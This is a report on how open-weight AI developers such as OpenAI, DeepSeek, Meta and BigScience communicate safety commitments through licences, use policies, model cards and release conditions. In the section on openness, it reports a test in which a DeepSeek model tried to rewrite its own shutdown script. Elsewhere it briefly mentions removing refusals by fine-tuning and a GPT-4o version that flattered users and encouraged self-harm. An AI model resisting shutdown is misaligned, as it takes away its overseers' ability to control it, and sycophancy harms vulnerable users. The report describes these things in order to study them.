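# How open-weight AI developers communicate safety commitments to users and regulators

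## What open-weight developers can promise, and to whom

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek and Z.AI in China and OpenAI and Amazon in the United States have published such models. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of its control over how people use it, so it communicates its safety commitments mainly through documents, such as a licence, a list of forbidden uses, a technical description, a rule about what it will release, or a statement to the press or lawmakers. Here, a safety commitment means a developer's public statement about a model's safety, the developer's own conduct, or what users may do.

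### Weights, open weights and open source

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Training, which is the expensive part, adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples, so whoever has the finished weights has most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

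People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

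Ergo falls short on both counts. Amazon withheld the training data and code, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026), and companies that sell access to AI models need a separate deal with Amazon once their group earns more than $20 million a year. The licence also binds every user to Amazon's acceptable use policy, as Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records continuing disagreement over which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source, and whether use restrictions are compatible with open source at all. The missing data and code matter for safety commitments because outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves, but without them they have little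 means of confirming what the developer says about how it was trained.

### What changes at release

The alternative to downloading a model is hosted access, in which people use the model through a website or an API (a connection between pieces of software) while it stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. Whoever runs the service can check who its customers are, close accounts, and apply service-level safeguards, which are filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring for misuse. Many models are available both ways. Ergo, for example, is hosted on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and can be downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing model files.

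A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was taken down after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

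Service-level safeguards are not part of the weights either. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave it switched off. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, so companies may have to supply the missing controls themselves (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

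A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. But they can then train the refusals away, either deliberately or by accident. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. That count shows how common the practice is, but doesn't measure the resulting harm.

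Determined users also get past hosted models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that few people can retrain them, which is why Tse and colleagues see the misuse risk at the frontier as concentrated among well-resourced actors. But one such actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data seems to be the most durable protection, because it leaves less for anyone to bring back later. But a user can still give the model the missing information while it runs, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of such filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Even so, a developer's promise that a model never learned something generally holds longer than a promise that it will refuse to help with it.

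### Three kinds of commitment

*Claims about the model* take the form "we tested it for X". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a demanding test in which OpenAI staff acted as attackers and fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability under OpenAI's own safety framework.

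Open release makes such claims unusually easy to examine. A researcher, a rival or a regulator can download the same file and test it without asking permission, and the developer cannot quietly change the model between tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis now runs a safety index covering open-weight and proprietary models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). But rerunning a test on the released model doesn't show what the developer did before release, and few outsiders could match the resources OpenAI put into its simulated attack. Outsiders have even less to go on when a developer reports no safety tests. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and Transformer observed that nobody outside the company could tell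 whether DeepSeek had skipped them or withheld the results.

If a claim about a model proves false, the developer can correct the document and publish a better version of the model, but nothing forces people already using the old version to switch.

*Pledges about the developer* take the form "we will not release if Y". Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made one on 3 December 2026, in a policy under which approving a model for hosted access no longer means approving it for download. Outsiders are much less able to check these pledges. They can see whether the weights were released, but to judge whether Y was true at the time, they would need to know the internal test results and who signed off. That information stays inside the company unless it gives an auditor access or a regulator compels disclosure.

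Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but implementation was mixed and the commitments are hard to verify from outside, according to *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Some commitments give outsiders almost no basis for holding a developer to account. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight series to date without publicly assessing it against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing an assessment, so Meta broke no commitment by not doing so. If a developer does break a commitment when it releases a model, it can't undo the breach because the weights are already public, so any consequences have to come from regulators, customers or the press.

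*Rules for users* take the form "you may not do Z". The operator of a hosted service can often see a violation and close the account, but hosting does not guarantee that anyone is watching. Amazon, for example, advertises that Bedrock stores neither the prompts Ergo receives nor the answers it gives. With a downloaded copy, the only person certain to know of a violation is the one running it. The developer would have to learn of the violation, identify who was responsible and bring a legal claim, and the copy would keep running in the meantime. Meta explicitly prohibited military use in its licence, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as evidence that such terms are often hard to enforce.

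Outsiders can check a test result more easily than any other commitment, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Most breaches of licence rules go unseen, even though these rules are the commitments most clearly written to be binding.

### Audiences and channels

Four groups receive these commitments. Downstream developers build on, modify or run a model someone else released. End users use the finished product, often without knowing which model it uses. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope store the model files and accompanying documents, and may have their own content rules. Regulators and lawmakers decide what developers must disclose and whether voluntary commitments are enough.

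An open-weight developer has five main channels for communicating safety commitments. A licence sets the legal terms on which others may use, change and pass on the weights. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, either in the licence or in a separate document. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance, limits and risks. Release conditions are the developer's published rules on what it must show before it releases weights. Other commitments appear in public statements, such as launch announcements, letters and testimony.

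One developer can give different impressions through different channels. In its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers that the models offer "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models", citing internal benchmark results. In the model card, it tells them that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its hosted products. It also explains that it chose the term "model card" over "system card" because other people will build the systems around these models. The claim about safety standards is compatible with the warning about safeguards, since the first concerns the model and the second concerns the service around it, but a manager who read only the announcement could easily miss the difference.

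### One release, from developer to end user

Suppose a fictional developer, Harrow Labs, uploads the weights of its model, Harrow-1, to a hosting site with a licence, an acceptable use policy and a model card. In the model card, Harrow reports that the model refused 96 of 100 dangerous requests. On its own website, Harrow posts its release conditions and a letter to a parliamentary committee.

A week later a volunteer compresses Harrow-1 to run on cheaper machines, and uploads the smaller version with a two-line description and no licence file. The missing licence is realistic, since Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people re-upload modified models. An engineer at an insurance company picks the compressed copy because it fits on the company's server, and builds an assistant that helps customers file claims.

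| Party | What they see | What they would have to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Harrow's licence, use policy and model card; the volunteer's two lines | Harrow's release conditions |
| Insurance company | The volunteer's two lines | Harrow's licence, use policy and model card, on a different page of the site |
| Customer | The insurer's terms of use, perhaps a notice that an AI is answering | Everything Harrow wrote, starting with the model's name |
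| Regulator | Harrow's release conditions and its letter; the public model card | Harrow's internal test records; the insurer's choice of model |

A careful insurer would close some of these gaps. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, tells companies to start with the licence and, if the weights came through an intermediary, to trace their history as far as they can. Microsoft and NVIDIA go further and recommend using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, before anyone tests how it behaves. They recommend this because compression can weaken a model's safeguards while leaving its ordinary performance intact. The Harrow-1 assistant might therefore handle claims well but refuse far fewer than 96 requests in 100.

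The insurer could also have paid a cloud company to run the original model. Amazon began offering OpenAI's open-weight models this way in August 2025. Its *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* says an optional Amazon filter blocks up to 88% of harmful content. A customer using that filter receives safety claims from two companies, OpenAI's about the model and Amazon's about the filter. The customer may also get contractual protection, whereas Cooley warns that companies running a model themselves may have no provider to compensate them for harmful or inaccurate output.

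Suppose the assistant gives a customer dangerous advice. Harrow's test result was accurate, but it was for a different file. The volunteer promised nothing. The insurer never read the use policy and may not know it exists. The customer complains to the insurer, the only company she knows to contact, and the insurer has to trace the model back through two uploads to find out what anyone promised. Casper and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of open-weight models, since it becomes harder to establish who is accountable for harm when many people modify and redistribute a model, often across several jurisdictions.

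## Ethical and engineering descriptions of safety

Developers can describe safety in ethical terms, by stating values, responsibilities and forbidden uses. For example, Harrow Labs might write that it builds AI responsibly and that nobody may use Harrow-1 to deceive people. An engineering description instead covers tests, thresholds, failure modes and technical safeguards. Harrow gave this kind of description when it reported that its model refused 96 of 100 dangerous requests.

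A developer's framing is easier to identify from what it promises than from single words, since "responsible" may introduce a test result and "safe" may express only a hope. A promise about aims or about how people should behave is ethical, while a promise about a measurement or a technical control is engineering. How much a promise is worth depends on whether an outsider could check it and whom it binds, both of which depend less on the framing than one might expect.

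### Four commitments put to the test

BigScience, the international research project that built the language model BLOOM, adapted BLOOM's licence into a general one for other developers (BigScience, 2022). It is a responsible AI licence, or RAIL, which grants broad rights but contains use restrictions that people must pass on with the model. In the preamble, BigScience writes that the licence "strives for both the open and responsible downstream use of the accompanying model". The licence ends with an acceptable use policy that lists 13 forbidden uses, one of which is "to impersonate or attempt to impersonate (e.g. deepfakes) others without their consent".

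OpenAI and DeepSeek describe safety in engineering terms. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that the version its staff had fine-tuned for misuse did not reach "High" capability. DeepSeek's release conditions of December 2026 put models into three tiers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company cannot publish weights in the highest tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

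| Commitment | What the developer promises | Could an outsider check it? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence preamble | An aim, that use will be open and responsible | No, because people disagree about what is responsible | Nobody |
| Acceptable use policy | Nothing about itself; it forbids users to impersonate people | Sometimes. A victim may find the deepfake without learning which model made it | Anyone using the model under the licence |
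| Model card | That a past test gave a certain result | Partly. Anyone can fine-tune the same weights, but few can match OpenAI's effort | Nobody |
| Release conditions | To withhold weights until it has recorded a sufficient margin | Barely. Outsiders see whether the weights came out, but not the records | DeepSeek, by its own choice |

In these examples, engineering commitments aren't always easier for outsiders to check than ethical ones. Someone who finds a deepfake of herself has at least seen the harm, but nobody outside DeepSeek can see its safety margin. BigScience also forbids people to spread machine-generated content without labelling it, and readers can sometimes spot violations. A technical term such as "safety margin" can make a commitment sound verified when only the developer has the evidence.

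### BigScience's charter and licence

BigScience began with an explicit statement of values. Hugging Face led the project, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). In its ethical charter, BigScience describes a community of more than 900 researchers and communities from 50 countries. Participants contributed their views, specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision, and any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object.

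The charter separates intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are means to them. Openness, inclusivity and responsibility are intrinsic. Explaining the research clearly to the public is extrinsic because it serves openness, and the project could replace it with a better means. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distinction matters because a company could meet a goal of transparency by being entirely open about collecting all its users' personal data, without doing anything admirable.

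The case study *BigScience* (2022) describes the charter as the basis for decisions about both training BLOOM and creating ROOTS, the collection of text used to train it. But the charter applied only to members. BigScience acknowledged that it could not predict everything others would do with its work, and referred readers to the licence and the model card for guidance on those uses. In the first BLOOM licence, BigScience names both the charter and the model cards as influences. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, legal scholars worked on the project's questions in nine jurisdictions during a week-long event.

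Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, argues that a developer who picks a standard open-source licence may appear to be telling the public to do whatever it wants. Until BigScience released its licence, almost the only alternative for a worried developer was to keep the model closed. He expects the new licences, which restrict how a model may be used, to work mainly through social pressure. Software developers broadly understand what the MIT licence stands for, whatever its exact legal terms, and he thinks use restrictions could become norms in the same way as each person who shares a model passes them on. Each of those people could also enforce the restrictions but would have no duty to.

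Muñoz Ferrandis made this prediction as a member of both Hugging Face and the initiative promoting these licences. Tse and colleagues found that restrictions do not reliably survive re-uploading, which counts against the prediction because copies without the restrictions can hardly spread the norm.

### What open-source norms do to responsibility

BigScience's participants wanted to take some responsibility for how others used their model. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed contributors to an open-source project with a different starting point. The project makes software for deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos that typically put one person's face on another's body. Because the interviews cover a single project, they show how some contributors reason but not how common that reasoning is.

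Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, lists four arguments from the study that contributors used to decline responsibility. They appealed to "Freedom Zero", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, and to openness itself. They also argued that the software was like a hammer, whose maker cannot be blamed for how people use it, and that the technology was inevitable.

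However, contributors refused to help people who were making non-consensual pornography and banned them from the project's forums, as Stack Overflow (2022) recounts. They felt unable to prohibit this use outright because they had released the software under a permissive licence, and they knew that the people they banned could keep using it. One contributor remarked that open source's strength is also its weakness. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) draws on the study to point out that stricter rules also carry a risk, because people who dislike them can copy the project and continue elsewhere, where the original contributors have no influence.

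Widder distinguishes harms that come from how software is built from harms that come from how people use it. Openness helps developers address the first kind. If a face-swapping program works badly on dark skin, anyone can read the code, find the fault and propose a repair. But according to the summary of his interview in the Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, openness reduces accountability for how people use the software.

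BigScience's ban on impersonation would have given these contributors the legal grounds they lacked, but it would not have removed any copies of the software. A contributor who believes in Freedom Zero would presumably also object to the ban. That objection still matters for open-weight models because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

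### Openness as a source of safety

Some researchers argue that openness itself makes AI safer. In 2023 more than 1,800 people signed a letter, coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University, calling openness "an antidote not a poison". In November 2024 the two organisations brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

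Open-weight developers argue that releasing a model's weights helps safety because researchers can study what happens inside the model as well as the answers it gives. Gemma Scope, for example, is a public set of tools that separate the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into pieces that people can try to interpret. Developers also argue that safety tools can be shared. If one group publishes a good content filter, others can adapt it to their own language or product instead of depending on one company's idea of what is harmful. People running their own copy of a model also avoid being surprised by a provider's update.

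François and colleagues compare this with the long debate over publishing security tools that both attackers and defenders can use. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that publication helps defenders more, partly because many attackers would get the tools anyway. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a company can usually patch a software flaw once it learns of it, while no patch protects the target of a deepfake and a developer cannot repair copies of a model that other people already have.

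The proceedings argue for a position, and many participants came from organisations that release open models or tools, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Participants acknowledged a shortage of safety benchmarks for images and for multiple languages, weak defences against attacks on AI agents, and too few ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part. They also said that people who add safeguards to open models often find that the available tools don't work together.

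Beyond missing tools, the main objection is that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, as Tan and colleagues write even though they support open AI. Many are research products never prepared for public use, and volunteers and underfunded groups struggle to pay for continued testing and monitoring. Developers also make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, and outsiders often never see that data.

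ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. It tried to in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Testing the same model under both conditions isolates the effect of the safeguards, so it is more informative than comparing an open model with another company's closed one. However, the test covered only one behaviour in one model, and the 12% rate is not reassuring for the hosted version.

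Tan and colleagues point out that outside testers often cannot tell which version of a hosted model they are testing, and that the company can withdraw their access. The case for openness is therefore strongest as a claim that outsiders can examine a model, and much weaker as a claim that they will do so or that anyone will fix the problems they find. A developer that tells the public openness makes a model safe has not committed itself or anyone else to examining the model or fixing those problems.

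### The words OpenAI uses

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, measured how often OpenAI uses ethical vocabulary. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 publications that mention ethics, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted each concept by year, and used software to find clusters of related phrases. They also read the passages on ethics to see how the word was used.

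Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the peak year, "ethics" appeared 7 times, compared with 386 times for "risk" and 687 for "safe" and "safety". The article that used the word most was about OpenAI's new chief compliance officer, and used it only because it was in his previous job title. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word in the text.

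Wilfley and colleagues reviewed 180 academic publications and found that 31 (17.2%) mentioned ethics. Two of the three that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, which suggests to the researchers that outside partners encourage more explicit discussion of ethics.

The gap between 7 and 687 is far too large to be an accident of counting, but it is harder to interpret. A yearly total rises when a company publishes more, so the ratio between the counts of two words is more informative than the growth of either. Words also change their meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A developer can also use an ethical framing without the word "ethics", as in a list of forbidden uses or perhaps an article about protecting children.

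Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant "ethics washing", the use of ethics to improve a reputation without accepting any real constraint. This conclusion doesn't fit well with their main result, because a company that almost never mentions ethics gains little reputation from the word. They argue more persuasively that "safety" has replaced "ethics", and that this favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and the people AI affects. Because they studied published texts, they can't show what OpenAI did internally, and they call for research comparing companies' statements with their practices.

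The study is also weak evidence about open-weight developers. Wilfley and colleagues chose OpenAI because they judged that it alone met their four criteria, which included advanced models, a dated public archive and at least five years of recurring public use of terms such as "ethics" and "safety". In 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI used "safe" and "safety" most, it was known mainly for hosted models, where it could rely on its own filters and monitoring. The collection ends in July 2025, the month before OpenAI released gpt-oss. A developer that publishes weights has more reason to write rules for users it cannot monitor, and BigScience's documents are full of ethical vocabulary. DeepSeek also uses such vocabulary in its general documentation, where it writes of promoting "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security". A study of OpenAI cannot show which of these developers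 is typical, and Wilfley and colleagues recommend comparing companies and countries.

### What each framing leaves out

The best argument for ethical language is that it identifies who might get hurt. BigScience's forbidden uses include harming minors, impersonating people without their consent, exploiting groups made vulnerable by age or disability, and making predictions about people in asylum cases. A refusal rate does not show who might be harmed. Someone with no technical training can recognise her own situation in BigScience's list.

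The main weakness of an ethical description of safety is that outsiders struggle to verify it. BigScience forbids any use that has the effect of discriminating on legally protected grounds. To show that a company had broken this rule, an outsider would need records of how it treated different groups, which the company may have no duty to share. General principles are even harder to verify. Pistilli and colleagues observe that many AI charters aim to be universal and end up vague, listing goals without explaining how anyone will reach them. Even an old charter can hide disagreement. Italy's version of the Hippocratic Oath forbids doctors to perform acts aimed at causing death, while the American version has no such line.

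Engineering language lets people with different values examine the same evidence. If Harrow reports 96 refusals, a critic can repeat the test and might find only 60. If a developer sets a threshold in advance, outsiders also know what result should change its plans, which they can't learn from a general promise of responsibility.

Engineering descriptions of safety can omit harms that nobody has measured. Because multilingual benchmarks are scarce, as François and colleagues describe, a developer can publish excellent safety scores without knowing how its model behaves for many of its users. Choosing what to test is therefore a decision about whose safety counts. DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not discrimination or privacy. BigScience's list covers hacking and weapons only through a general ban on illegal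 use. The two overlap most clearly on manipulation. The documents differ partly because DeepSeek was writing about large-scale risks and BigScience about everyday uses of a much less capable model, but either one alone gives a very incomplete idea of what can go wrong.

### An ethics committee with capability thresholds

Ethical and engineering descriptions of safety can support each other. For instance, whether a language model violates people's privacy depends partly on how likely it is to memorise and repeat documents about them, which researchers can measure. Pistilli and colleagues use this example to argue that people need technical documentation to apply ethical and legal rules.

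DeepSeek's policy combines an engineering measurement with an ethical judgment. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company compares each unreleased model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading hosted ones. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight models in a given risk area, DeepSeek can release it after an ordinary safety assessment. If it equals or exceeds them, a new AI Technology Ethics Committee must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and approve the release before DeepSeek publishes the weights.

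Deciding which risks are unacceptable depends on values as well as measurements. Tests may show how much a model helps an attacker, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much. DeepSeek describes its red lines, the risks it will not accept, as based mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

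Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek's committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. The published description includes no seat for people the models might harm and no right to object like the one BigScience gave its members. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether AI companies will keep their self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. At DeepSeek, the committee that settles such a conflict would include managers and product staff.

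## Licences and acceptable use policies

An open-weight developer can set rules for strangers only because they need its permission to copy, change and use the weights. A licence gives that permission, and the developer can attach rules about conduct to it. Use restrictions, the clauses that forbid particular uses of a model, therefore usually start in the licence. Licences can also include terms about money, and some recent ones contain far more about money than about conduct.

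### How a use restriction is written

The OpenRAIL-M licence that BigScience published in August 2022 has four parts: a grant of rights, a list of forbidden uses, a duty to pass that list on, and the consequences of ignoring it. "Open" in the name means anyone may use and redistribute the model without paying, and "M" stands for "model".

Under the BigScience licence, everyone who contributed to the model gives the user a worldwide, permanent, irrevocable and free copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute it, plus a similar licence to any patents involved. BigScience modelled this part on permissive open-source licences, and a user who read only this part could reasonably conclude that the licence allows any use.

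BigScience's licence grants rights "subject to the terms and conditions" of the whole document, and paragraph 5 forbids every use in an attached list of 13. Some entries ban a purpose, such as exploiting minors. Others ban an effect, so a company can break the ban on discrimination without meaning to. A few ban whole kinds of work, such as giving medical advice or interpreting medical results, however carefully it is done. BigScience says it chose uses that could be harmful because of either the user's intent or the model's technical limits. The medical ban presumably reflects how unreliable language models were in 2022, but it would still apply to a clinic giving medical advice with a much better model under the same licence today.

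BigScience also has to reach people who never deal with it directly, so anyone who shares the model must include the same restrictions in their own agreement "as an enforceable provision", tell recipients about them and provide a copy of the licence. They may change almost all the other terms. On paper, this duty is hard to escape because "distribution" includes running the model as a hosted service, and a "derivative" includes a new model trained on the original's output to behave similarly. If Harrow Labs had used this licence, the volunteer who uploaded a compressed Harrow-1 with no licence file would have broken it immediately.

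BigScience included no clause that ends the licence for someone who breaks these rules. The only termination clause takes the patent licence away from a user who sues someone for patent infringement over the model. For misuse, BigScience reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but this is of little help when the model file is on someone else's computer. A developer could still argue that a forbidden use never had permission, since the grant was subject to the list, and a user could answer that the grant was irrevocable. BigCode, a later project that built the code-writing model StarCoder, dealt with this problem by stating in its licence that obeying the list is "a condition to the grants".

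BigScience leaves enforcement to whichever developer adopts the licence. In an FAQ about the licence, it argues that the restrictions deter people even when nobody enforces them, because someone could enforce them. It also invites anyone with a forbidden but harmless use to ask the developer for an exception.

The safety commitment in a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) consists of rules for how other people may use the model. The developer itself promises almost nothing. It supplies the model "as is", excludes nearly all liability, and makes the user accountable for whatever the model generates.

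Developers who adopt the licence can also edit its list of restrictions. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, Stability AI and the research group CompVis deleted two restrictions when they adapted the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. One required people to label machine-generated content. The other banned impersonation, including deepfakes, and was the clause most obviously relevant to an image generator. Some deepfakes would still break the licence, because the bans on defamation, harassment and harming minors stayed.

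### Harassment under three sets of rules

Meta keeps its list of forbidden uses outside the licence. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow an acceptable use policy on Meta's website. Anyone who distributes the model must include a notice file, which names the licence but none of the forbidden uses. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) directs users to a web address for the most recent copy, so the rules may have changed since a user downloaded the model. Google also keeps the policy for its Gemma models on a web page. BigScience's list of forbidden uses is part of the licence and does not change.

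All three developers forbid harassment, and McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, use this as an example of how similar the lists have become. The wording still differs enough to matter:

- BigScience forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".
- Meta's Llama policy forbids people to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying of individuals or groups.
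- Google's Gemma policy forbids generating content that may harm people. One of its examples is "facilitating methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others".

Suppose a restaurant critic uses a model to sharpen a savage review. She has probably broken the licence under BigScience's rule, because the review disparages someone. She almost certainly hasn't under Meta's rule, unless the review becomes abusive. Whether she has broken Google's rule depends on whether "insult" covers criticism of the food or only of the person who cooked it.

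Suppose a company sells an app that writes cruel messages for teenagers to send to classmates. Meta's rule plainly covers the company, because the company facilitates bullying even if it never sends a message. Google's rule probably does too. BigScience's entry on harassment is aimed more at the person doing the harassing, but paragraph 5 requires the company to make its customers follow the list, which it could hardly do while selling an app built for bullying.

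A developer who combines all three models in one product has to follow all three rules, which in practice means following the strictest wording on each point. Few small companies are likely to compare the texts this closely.

A use policy can also affect what a model refuses to do, so it can have some effect even if the developer never takes anyone to court. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the risks Meta tried to reduce when it trained Llama 2 on human feedback closely match the uses its policy forbids. These include criminal activity, hateful content and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Users who never read the policy may therefore still have requests refused because of it, at least until someone trains the refusals away.

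The list does not show who is exempt. Meta's policy forbids military use, but in 2024 Meta made Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The exception reportedly extended to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI* notes that the decision came three days after Reuters reported on Chinese military work with Llama. Meta called the permitted uses "responsible and ethical". A developer is free to waive its own rule, as BigScience also offers to do, but a ban that depends on which country's military wants the model reflects the developer's view of allies more than its view of the dangers of military AI.

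Use policies can also limit who gets a licence. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that the Llama 4 policy withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. This restriction does not apply to end users of products that include the models.

### Permissive licences, with and without a policy

Many developers place no restrictions on how their models are used. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, a user mainly has to keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies. McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi among the well-known families whose licences contain no use restrictions. DeepSeek restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

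A licence without restrictions contains no safety commitment, but that doesn't show that the developer is careless. DeepSeek, for example, now has detailed release conditions.

Some developers choose a permissive licence and publish advice or rules separately. Microsoft does this with Phi. It asks users to comply with the law and to think carefully before using the model where mistakes could have serious consequences. Meta goes further with Muse Glimmer, if the hosting company Baseten describes the terms accurately. Baseten tells customers that the model is under Apache 2.0 and that their rights are also "subject to its terms and usage policy".

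Publishing a list of forbidden uses beside a permissive licence can leave readers with conflicting accounts of what is allowed. Suppose Harrow had released Harrow-1 under Apache 2.0 and posted a page forbidding harassment. An insurer's lawyer who read only the licence would report that the insurer may use the model for anything, while a journalist who read only the page would report that Harrow bans harassment. If the page is binding, the lawyer's advice is wrong and Harrow-1 is not really under Apache 2.0 as people understand it. If it isn't binding, Harrow has published a request that looks like a rule. Anyone redistributing the model could comply with Apache 2.0 without including the page. The same would be true of any list of forbidden uses that Alibaba published beside an Apache-licensed Qwen model.

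Developers have an understandable reason to pair a standard licence with a separate acceptable use policy. Company lawyers know the standard licences and can approve them quickly. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that custom licences add legal risk because they are unfamiliar, restrictive and unclearly drafted. A separate policy lets the developer keep the familiar licence and still object publicly to misuse. That seems reasonable if the developer presents the policy as guidance, as Microsoft does. It is more misleading to write the policy as a set of prohibitions when the licence doesn't refer to it.

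Stand-alone policies can be specific about dangers that BigScience barely mentioned. The *Model Acceptable Use Policy* of Thinking Machines, an American AI company, forbids using the company's models to help create weapons that could cause mass casualties or to attack critical infrastructure.

### How common use restrictions are

McDuff and colleagues examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face in 2025, of which about 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% of models had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. These percentages must be shares of the licensed models, because together they make 73.6%, and 73.6% of the whole collection would be about 1.25 million models, more than the number with any licence.

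| Licence | Models (approx.) | Share of licensed models | Share of all models (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With use restrictions | 79,000 | 12.1% | 5% |
| Open-source | 400,000 | 61.5% | 23% |
| Other | 172,000 | 26.4% | 10% |
| None | 1,054,000 | – | 62% |

The last row matters most to anyone hoping to communicate safety through licences. About three in five models came with no licence, so people who downloaded them from that page received neither clear permission nor rules for using them. Harrow's volunteer would be among them.

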